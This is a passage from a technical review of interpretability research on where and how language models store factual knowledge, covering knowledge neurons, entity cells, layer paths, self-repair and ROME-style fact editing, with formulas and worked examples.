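Later work supports distinguishing answers that use stored information about the subject from those that do not, but it also shows that answers using stored information can be wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested Llama-3-8B on 12,293 prompts based on Wikidata, and it answered 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In 1,406 cases the change was larger than the average for correct answers, which they took as a sign that the error came from an association with the subject. An example would be completing "Barack Obama was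 born in the city of" with "Chicago".

Inside the model, these errors looked much like correct answers. Corrupting the subject's vectors had a similarly strong effect on both. Probes trained to separate these errors from correct answers scored between 0.58 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for the other 7,381 wrong answers. Some of the similarity follows from how Cheang and colleagues chose the groups, since an answer that depends on attention to the subject will probably depend on the subject's vectors too. They repeated the main experiments with Mistral-7B and found the same pattern.

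A model that has learned only to associate Obama with Chicago would be wrong about where he was born but right about where he taught law. PRISM's filters might still count the second answer as "exact fact recall", because Obama is famous, his name does not suggest Chicago, and the model might repeat the answer when the question is reworded. A stricter test would ask about several cities in the same person's life and keep the fact only if the model can tell them apart.

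Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found a related split in 12 models. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was false, then blocked information from the key words of the question. Some of the probes' predictions changed, mostly for popular entities, while others stayed the same and seemed to depend on the answer alone. Because the probes classify finished answers, this is only indirect evidence about recall.

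Models that reason before answering can also infer a correct answer they have not stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives an example in which a model combines the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk, a Manchester club, hosted new bands in the 1990s. The paper argues, however, that reasoning mainly helps models recall stored facts. PRISM largely avoids such inference by examining the very next token.

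### Page views as a stand-in for memory

PRISM's use of popularity comes from Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), who introduced PopQA in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They found that models answer more questions correctly when the subject's Wikipedia page has more views. The correlation was about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model they tested, but about 0.1 for GPT-Neo-1.3B, which is close to GPT-2 XL in size. Small models get few of these questions right, which limits how strong the correlation can be. For questions about countries, accuracy was high and did not rise with popularity, probably because the models could guess.

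Page views can mislead because they count readers, while a model learns from its training text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often 2,000 Wikidata entities appear in the data used to train OLMo. The counts had a rank correlation of 0.76 with page views across all the entities, but only 0.10 among the rarest. The study's design also raised the overall correlation, because it combined the most frequent and rarest entities in the sample and left out those in between.

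Other studies disagree about the strength of the link. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.81 between popularity and frequency in The Pile, a widely used training dataset, for 525 concepts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of 0.35 between page views and frequency in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Counting how often an entity occurs in Wikidata is not clearly better, since *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.29 between those counts and frequency in OLMo's training text. Page views are probably good enough to separate very famous subjects from very obscure ones, but the difference between scores of 900 and 1,100 means little.

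A person's popularity also doesn't show how often a particular fact about them appears in text. Millions of people may read about a singer whose place of birth appears in only a few documents. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and recorded which entities each passage mentioned, including indirect mentions such as "the team". The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy on PopQA better than page views did. A passage can mention both without stating the fact, but this count is closer to what PRISM needs.

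A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as models improve. *When the Text Is Silent* (November 2026) tested three models on public figures and found that the models recognised nearly all of the figures, even among the third with the fewest page views. The models also matched slightly misspelled names to the real people. A new version of PRISM would therefore need a different test for obscure subjects, and invented names unlike those of any real person.

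## Is a fact held in one place or spread over many layers?

Causal tracing restores whole layers, often ten at a time, so it can't show whether a recalled fact depends on one neuron or on thousands. Some researchers have therefore searched for single neurons. Others have searched for the smallest set of layers that can produce an answer, or for the components that support a fact in one kind of question. Their conclusions seem to conflict, partly because a neuron tied to an entity differs from a neuron tied to one fact about it.

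### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT for neurons that make a particular answer more likely, such as "Dublin" for the capital of Ireland. A neuron here is one key-value pair in an MLP. They raised each neuron's activation $w$ in small steps from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and added up the effect on $P$, the probability of the right answer:

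$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

For each prompt, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons whose attribution scores were more than a fifth of the highest score. It then discarded neurons that did not recur across differently worded prompts for the same fact, since these probably responded to the wording. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers of a 12-layer model.

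That number is less informative than it looks, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the filter for each relation until the average was between two and five. They also examined neurons only at the masked token, where BERT fills in the answer. The search could therefore find neurons that help produce "Dublin", but not detect anything that happens at the word "Ireland".

Setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. Dai and colleagues also tried to edit facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' value vectors and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, while the same change to random neurons never succeeded.

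If these neurons were the only store of the fact, removing them should have lowered the answer's probability by much more than 29%. Some of the neurons may not be specific to one fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, or about 30% of a typical fact's set, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT that supports "this" and "that", and another that supports "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, along with "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but can also describe something singular, as in "scattered rioting". Changing such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word.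 For facts, they cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Their results are good evidence that a handful of neurons usually doesn't determine the answer, but weaker evidence that MLPs store no facts, because the same layers could store both facts and grammatical patterns. Part of the disagreement is about what should count as knowledge, and experiments on neurons can't settle that.

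### Neurons for entities

Yona and colleagues looked for a neuron tied to Barack Obama, for example, instead of one tied to Obama's birthplace. They call such neurons entity cells. For each of 200 popular entities from PopQA, they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", then recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to a standardised value $z$, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. Each neuron's stability score is

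$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron whose $z$ averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1 scores about 100. If the standard deviation were 5, it would score only 20. The score therefore favours neurons that respond strongly to the name whatever attribute the prompt mentions.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of entities. Some of this concentration may come from the score itself. The attribute comes before the name in these prompts, so it can affect the name's vector only through attention. Less of that information has reached the vector in the earliest layers, so activations there should vary less between prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the top neurons were generally deeper and more widely spread in four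 models from other families. Yona and colleagues also warn that using only two prompts per entity can make the results unstable. With two prompts, a neuron can score highly because its two values happen to be close.

They next tested whether the chosen neuron affects recall. Multiplying the activation of Obama's neuron by −3 reduced recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 on a normalised scale, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed an automated version of this test, which required a substantial loss of recall for the matching entity without a general breakdown in the model's output. But a factor of −3 reverses the neuron's contribution and triples its size, which is a stronger change than removing the neuron. The test therefore shows that the neuron can disrupt recall, but not that the model would fail to recall facts about Obama without it.

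Yona and colleagues tested whether a single neuron could restore facts about an entity whose name had been removed. They replaced the name in each question with "X", set the vector at "X" to an average over entities, and then activated one entity's neuron. They used only the 109 questions that the model had passed with the name present. Activating the matching neuron put the start of a right answer back among the model's top five tokens for 63.3% of these questions, compared with 1.8% for the average vector alone and 1.8% for another entity's neuron. Activating five neurons instead of one made almost no difference.

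The comparison with another entity's cell makes it hard to argue that just any strong push would produce this result. But 63.3% probably overstates what the cell does in ordinary use, because the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the usual difference from the average, and reported the best result. They acknowledge that a fixed strength would be a stricter test.

The neurons seem to respond to more than one form of a name. The search found one neuron for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", one for both "FBI" and its full form, and one for "Paris" in several scripts. But a neuron is not always specific to one entity. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end with the same word, and the search used the last token, so these neurons may respond to that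 word or to something the two entities have in common.

Evidence from other model families is weaker. Here, an entity counts as restored if activating up to five of its neurons, at the best strength for that entity, brought back enough of the answer's probability and beat the controls:

| Model | Entities that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of these, entities restored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
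| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, so ordinary fine-tuning mostly leaves the cells in place. The newer Qwen3-8B also had candidate cells in early layers, but changing them had weaker effects. In OLMo-7B, suppressing an entity's cell also harmed recall of facts about the control entity.

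All 200 entities are popular, and a model might develop a dedicated neuron only for names it has seen very often. That could help explain why Nanda and colleagues found little overlap between the neurons that mattered for different facts about an athlete in Pythia-2.8b. The two studies also used different models and interventions, so they don't directly contradict each other.

### The layers that a name must pass through

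*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) studies whole layers instead of neurons. It tests which layers have to process an entity's name before the model can answer. The tests used 2,000 CounterFact prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). Each model had answered all its prompts correctly with a single token.

One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". Their first operation, called lock, copies the vectors at the tokens of "Angela Merkel" after some layer into every later layer, so the name receives no further processing. The rest of the prompt runs normally. If the researchers lock the name too early, the model may answer with something like "The". The first layer at which they can lock the name and still get "German" is where the model has processed the name enough.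 In this example, that is layer 9.

A second operation, isolate, tests whether the model needs all the layers up to that point:

1. The researchers run a matching prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and save the vectors at his name.
2. They take the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" and feed them straight into a later layer, skipping the layers before it.
3. In the skipped layers they insert the vectors for Gates, so that later tokens can't read anything about Merkel there.
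4. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers were not needed. The search keeps the longest jump that works and starts again from there.

A jump from the embeddings to layer 5 made the model answer "English", but a jump to layer 4 worked, and the next jump went from there to layer 8. The paper calls the result a minimal path. The researchers then searched again without requiring the path to end by the point found with that lock, to see whether later layers could serve the same function.

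| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer of the primary path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The word "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen3 better than Llama. Two-thirds of Llama's primary paths used every layer up to the end, and the average path skipped only 0.7 layers, compared with two for Qwen3.

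In both models, most names had to pass through several layers, so a single layer was rarely enough. This doesn't show that several layers store parts of the fact, because some may only combine "Angela" with "Merkel" or convert the result into a form that later layers can use. The researchers allow for these roles when they define a path, but they still conclude that the model stores each fact across several layers, which the paths alone can't establish.

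### Has the model found the answer by layer 5?

Lock stops processing only at the name. The token "is" still passes through all 32 layers, with its own attention and MLPs. The locked vector might encode only that the subject is Angela Merkel, and the later computation at "is" might supply "German". We therefore can't conclude from lock that Llama has usually retrieved the attribute by about layer 5.

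Several of the paper's further tests are relevant to this possibility. In one, the researchers let the name follow its primary path, then overwrote its vectors with the Gates vectors in all later layers. The model stopped giving the right answer in more than 99% of cases. The later layers therefore need the processed vector, but they would need it whether it contained the answer or just the person's identity.

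The researchers also tried using only the final vector of the path. They inserted it in all later layers and put Gates's vectors in all earlier ones. Llama failed to give the right answer for 44.5% of prompts, and Qwen3 for 56.1%. The conflicting information about Gates could have caused these failures, but when the researchers inserted the same Merkel vector at every layer, with nothing about Gates, Llama still failed 37% of the time and Qwen3 62.7%. A vector that normally appears at layer 5 might not work properly at layer 0, so this test has a possible confound too. Still, the results suggest that the answer often depends on more than the final vector of the path.

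Some of the missing information seems to reach later tokens directly from earlier layers. About half of Llama's primary paths and 64% of Qwen3's included at least one layer that had to pass information about the entity to other tokens, instead of only transforming the name's own vector. About 15% of paths needed such a transfer at layer 0, where the attribute has presumably not been computed yet, so part of the computation probably happens at later tokens.

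Another test produced contrary evidence. Using a technique called Patchscopes, the researchers inserted vectors from each path into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model could write out the entity's full name. Llama succeeded for only 12.9% of its primary paths and Qwen3 for 9.1%. The researchers take this to mean that a model can retrieve an attribute without first forming an explicit representation of the entity's identity. But failure to decode the name is not strong evidence that the identity is missing, because a vector could identify Merkel well enough for later layers without enabling the model to write out her name.

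The athlete study of Pythia-2.8b supports early retrieval more directly, since a linear map could read the sport from the name alone by layer 6. Locking the same name and asking several questions about it would help. If every answer became available at the same layer, the locked vector might be mainly an identifier. If Merkel's mother tongue became available at layer 5 and her birthplace at layer 9, the layers in between would have to add something specific to the birthplace question. The published comparison of relations is too inconsistent to settle this. Questions about continents sometimes needed fewer layers than questions about headquarters, but the order changed between models and between primary and alternative paths.

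### Do the backup paths operate in normal use?

An alternative path shows that later layers can process a name successfully after an intervention, but not that they do so in an ordinary run. Llama's alternative paths skipped more than six layers on average, so some layers received vectors that normally occur only much earlier in the network.

The researchers repeated the search, giving skipped layers the latest vector from the path instead of the Gates vectors. Primary paths hardly changed, although the search had limited how deep they could go. The alternative paths remained about as long, but their average end layer rose from 13.9 to 17.7 in Llama and from 18.1 to 20.9 in Qwen3. The depth of an alternative path therefore depends partly on how the researchers intervene. They say it is unclear whether models use these later layers to process entities in normal runs, or whether the paths are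 remnants of training.

Even an unused path would matter to someone trying to remove a fact from a model, because later layers could still produce it. But the number of possible paths may exceed the number of stored copies. Two paths may share layers, and in about a third of prompts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other still gave the right answer. Both paths might also rely on the same computation at later tokens.

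### Self-repair after a component is removed

Models can also compensate when researchers remove (ablate) a component during an ordinary run. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair on 1,209 CounterFact prompts with Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model. They replaced one layer's output at the final token with that layer's output from another prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer.

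In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less once the component supporting that answer was gone. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The developers trained this model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair.

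Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a simple way to measure it for one attention head. Suppose that a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit. With no compensation, removing it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3:

$$\text{self-repair} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" tested whether later layers compensate when an attention head is removed. It found this self-repair in several model families, using ordinary text instead of a single task. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied a lot between tokens. Removing a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

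Some self-repair happens without a backup component. Before computing its output scores, a model divides the final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head often makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions end up larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured.

Self-repair makes it hard to find backups by removing components one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-2 small and the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads contribute heavily to predicting "Mary". Removing all three changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects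 of removing each head alone.

Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's importance twice, with the three main heads present and with them removed, and ranked heads by the increase. This ranking identified the eight backups much better than methods that examined only the intact model. The task is to repeat a name from the prompt, but the same problem could affect a search for facts. A neuron that matters only after another has failed would look irrelevant in Dai and colleagues' search.

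### Backups or counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) proposes that many "backup" components, which seem to switch on when another component fails, are already active and work against the main component like counterweights. In this account, removing the main component weakens their opposition, which looks like repair.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models whether factual statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of its preference for the right verdict. The researchers shifted these core neurons in steps from their normal activation towards the activation for the opposite verdict, and measured how other components responded. Write $\lambda$ for the position on this scale, where 1 is normal, 0 is halfway and −1 is fully reversed. The contribution of another component to the right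 verdict was roughly

$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

where $b$ is its contribution at the halfway point and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to the core. For a counterweight, $\gamma$ is negative, so its contribution rises steadily as the core's signal weakens. A true switch would stay flat at first and rise only after the signal had fallen below some level. Of the 81 neurons and other directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines also predicted the responses at intermediate steps that the researchers had left out when fitting them.

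A single ablation can't distinguish the two explanations, because it compares only two points on the scale. Gong and colleagues also compared two conditions, so their results don't show whether the heads switch on or respond in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues examined the same GPT-2 circuit and found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

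This result may not extend to the recall of particular facts, because the core neurons helped the models distinguish true statements from false ones in general. The researchers had also chosen candidate neurons whose outputs favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every recovery after ablation as evidence of a second copy of the fact.

### Different components for different questions

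A fact could also survive an intervention because another kind of question depends on different components, as Elhelo and colleagues found. To find the components for one fact in one format, such as an open question or multiple choice, they trained a mask that marks each attention head and MLP neuron as selected or not. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$$

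The first term is low when removing the selected components reduces the model to guessing. The second is low when restoring those components' normal activations recovers the answer in a prompt where a placeholder such as "xx" replaces the entity's name. The third penalises effects on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the selection small.

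In the official-language example, removing the selected components mainly harmed the target fact in the target format, with little effect on other facts in that format. Restoring the components' normal activations recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. The researchers tested the masks on wordings not used in training. They had also forced the masks for different formats to share no components, but when they dropped this rule, two formats' neurons still overlapped by only about 5%.

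Elhelo and colleagues argue that these results rule out a shared store with separate machinery for each format. Under that account, damaging the store should harm a fact in every format, and damaging one format's machinery should harm every fact in that format, but they observed neither effect.

The search for masks penalized any neuron that supports the fact in every format, so training would tend to leave such neurons out. The same penalty could partly explain the low overlap between masks. Restoring activations also doesn't rule out a shared store, because the restored components may carry information that other components supplied earlier in the normal run. The masks are good evidence that some components serve a particular fact in a particular format, but they don't show that nothing is shared.

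Elhelo and colleagues' training experiment doesn't depend on masks, and in it facts often failed to carry over from one format to another. However, they counted a format as learned once the model could produce a quarter of the facts in that format. A single weak record of a fact might be enough for an easy format but not yet for a harder one.

A statistical test addressed part of this problem. If facts differed only in strength and formats only in difficulty, the two effects should add up in the answer's log probability. They did not, and the combination of fact and format explained 23% of the variation in the final model. This makes a single record of each fact less plausible, though whether two effects add up can depend on the scale used to measure them.

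The separation also varies between formats. Removing the components for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions did more damage elsewhere than removing those for open questions and gap-filling. During training, facts the model could already generate were more likely to carry over to other formats than facts it could only pick from a set of options.

The models depended less on the components for a question's own format when they reasoned step by step. For questions about the country of a landmark, removing these components cut the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B by 20% to 72% when it answered directly, but by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the components for other formats had a larger effect when the models reasoned than when they answered directly. The models may restate the fact in another form before answering, which would explain this pattern. A study that forces an immediate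 answer may therefore underestimate what a model can still recall after an ablation.

### Can one neuron give access to facts spread over many layers?

A model could have an entity cell and still spread facts about that entity over several layers. Obama's cell, in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B, could help the model recognise his name, and MLPs in the next few layers could then add his birthplace, profession and other attributes, as in subject enrichment. Different heads and neurons could use those attributes to answer different kinds of question. Yona and colleagues themselves suggest that the cells give access to "distributed factual circuits", not that each cell contains everything the model has stored about an entity.

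On this account, activating one neuron could restore many answers, and suppressing it could block many, even though most of the stored information is elsewhere. Neither result would show that the neuron stores the facts.

The cell could still store some of them. A neuron always adds the same value vector, in varying amounts, so it can't select a birthplace for one question and a spouse for another. But one vector can represent several attributes at once, as Ravfogel and colleagues showed with small transformers, and later components could select the relevant one. To test whether the cell or later MLPs store these attributes, researchers could activate Obama's cell at "X" while fixing the later MLP outputs at that token to their values from a run without the cell. If the model still named Obama's spouse, the answer would have to come from the cell's own output or from computation at later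 tokens. If the answer disappeared, the later MLPs at "X" would be a better candidate for where it is stored.

The layer depths in the two findings are consistent with access followed by retrieval. Entity cells were mostly in layers 0 to 5, and names needed processing until about layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen3 8B. But the best evidence for entity cells comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which the path study did not include. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 5 of 40 suitable entities passed the restoration test. Nobody has yet shown, within a single model, a reliable entity cell giving access to facts stored over several layers.

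The work on question formats suggests a further test. If Obama's neuron is a shared point of access, suppressing it should impair the model's answers to open, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions about him. The masks would probably have missed such a neuron, because their training penalised effects on other formats. If suppressing it impaired answers in only one format, even the model's access to the entity would depend on the question's format.

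## Why do tracing, probing and editing point to different layers?

Meng and colleagues could change a fact by editing a single MLP, even though a model may spread that fact over several layers. They took this as support for their account of how facts are stored, because the best layers for editing were close to those identified by tracing. Hase and colleagues later compared the two methods fact by fact and found almost no relationship between their results. Probes often recover attributes best from much later layers.

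### How ROME writes a fact

ROME changes the second matrix of one MLP, $W$, which turns a key into a value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it works as follows:

1. Find a key for the subject. The researcher puts 50 short random texts in front of the name and records the activation that enters $W$ at the last token of the name. The average is the key $k_*$.
2. Find a value that produces the new answer. An optimiser searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the building stays a building. No weights change yet.
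3. Change $W$ so that it turns $k_*$ into $v_*$ and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which directions keys usually take in Wikipedia text. The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

Here is an invented example with two numbers per vector. The first number of a value favours "Seattle" and the second favours "Paris". Suppose that

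$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

Before the edit, $Wk_* = (2, 0)$, which favours Seattle. The value has to change by $(-2, 2)$. Since $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, the denominator is 1.25 and $\Lambda = (-1.6, 1.6)$. The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-0.4 & -1.6\\ 0.4 & 1.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & -0.6\\ 0.4 & 1.6\end{pmatrix}$$

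and $\hat{W}k_* = (0, 2)$, as required.

Another Seattle building has the key $(1, 0)$. The edit changes its value from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.6, 0.4)$, which still favours Seattle. Without $C$, the value would have become $(0, 1)$, and the model would have placed this building in Paris too. $C$ limits changes along the directions most common in ordinary text, so the model still places a building with the rarer key $(0, 1)$ in Paris after the edit.

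ROME's update becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, with "China" as the subject's only token. The denominator was about a thousand times outside its normal range, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose fiftyfold. A corrected version called R-ROME avoids this problem.

### The sweep over layers and tokens

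Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every layer of GPT-2 XL and at several tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token. There, edits in the middle layers generalised best to paraphrases and best protected neighbouring facts. Generalisation was highest at layer 18, close to the tracing peaks at layers 15 and 17. Meng and colleagues concluded that they accurately understood where and how the model stores facts.

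The agreement between tracing and editing is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods could favour the middle layers wherever the facts are. As the Space Needle example showed, the vector at "le" doesn't yet identify the building in the first layers, and it can no longer affect the answer near the end of the network. These limits apply to both methods.

A stricter test is whether a fact with an unusually strong trace at some layer is also unusually easy to edit there.

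### Comparing the methods fact by fact

Hase and colleagues ran this test on GPT-J with the 652 CounterFact facts described earlier. They edited each fact at nine of the 28 layers and measured how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability each edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*) - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

Each fact's tracing effect was the largest effect at any token from restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

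The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less informative than it seems because ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation must therefore come from that one layer, and the other scores were so high that they left little for tracing to explain. The paraphrase scores are a better test because they varied more within each layer. Layer choice explained 27.9% of the variation in those scores, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%, so tracing still helped very little.

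If most facts were spread over many layers, an edit at any layer might change part of the fact, which would also hide a relationship between tracing effects and editing success. Hase and colleagues checked this with 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers and got the same result. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

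### Making editing more like tracing

Injecting a false answer is quite different from restoring a true one, so Hase and colleagues designed four editing tasks closer to tracing. They tried each with ROME, with MEMIT (a related method that spreads its update over several layers), and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. The last column shows the most that tracing added to the variation explained by layer choice, for any of the four methods:

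| Task | Goal for "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" | Most added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when the name was noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
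| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the name is noisy | 3.2 points |

The erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is should help most with removing it. Tracing helped noticeably only with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing. With fine-tuning, tracing alone explained about 10% of the variation in results on that task, but the choice of layer also explained most of that. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from each fact's trace.

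These results don't contradict the sweep by Meng and colleagues, which compared averages over many facts. Tracing can suggest a range of layers where editing works well for a model overall, without showing which layer is best for editing a particular fact.

### One layer for nearly every fact

Later work suggests that the best layer for editing depends more on the model than on the fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) used R-ROME to edit each fact at every layer, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, the single layer scored 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in Llama-2-7B and 100% in Gemma-3-12B. Choosing a layer for each fact scored 100% in all three, although taking the best of dozens of attempts favours a high score.

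The gap was larger on WikiBio, which has longer texts. In GPT-2 XL, a single layer scored 82.6%, individually chosen layers scored 89.0%, and the layer chosen by tracing scored 68.9%. Tracing did better than picking layers at random, but a gradient-based method usually did better than tracing.

*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) seems to support using traces to choose layers. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to judge whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" are plausible, then edited the models to correct their mistakes. Choosing layers by a moving average of tracing effects, and allowing edits at the verb or object, improved GPT-2 XL's scores on two datasets by 4.58% and 1.99%. But they made both changes together and searched over several windows of layers, so it's unclear how much the traces contributed. The task also involved judging statements true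 or false rather than recalling facts about entities.

Researchers still use tracing to choose layers, and sometimes check the choice by testing edits. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used it to select layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but also compared edits in eight candidate ranges. *Moir* (2026) traced base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, and found that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that the best editing layers overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so it chose layers by measuring edits directly.

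### Overriding a fact stored elsewhere

Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers supply. The ROME formula shows how this could work.

Suppose in the two-number example that $W$ contributes nothing for the Space Needle, and that other layers add $(3, 0)$ to the residual stream. The optimiser might choose $v_* = (0, 5)$. The formula then gives

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{W}k_* + \begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\5\end{pmatrix}$$

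and "Paris" wins. The other layers still add "Seattle" as before.

Many layers could write the same content into the residual stream in this way. Hase and colleagues found this somewhat puzzling, since later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones. They cite the BERT study by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that rearranging layers arbitrarily does great damage, but Meng and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that layers can change places with little effect. Both may be right if only large rearrangements do much damage.

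An example from Benz and colleagues fits the idea of overriding. Unedited GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". When they converted the intermediate vectors into words, "South" became the top word at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to "Germany", "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. The edited answer doesn't seem to develop the way the original does. This is a single case, though, and ROME's optimised value may simply be stronger than a normal one.

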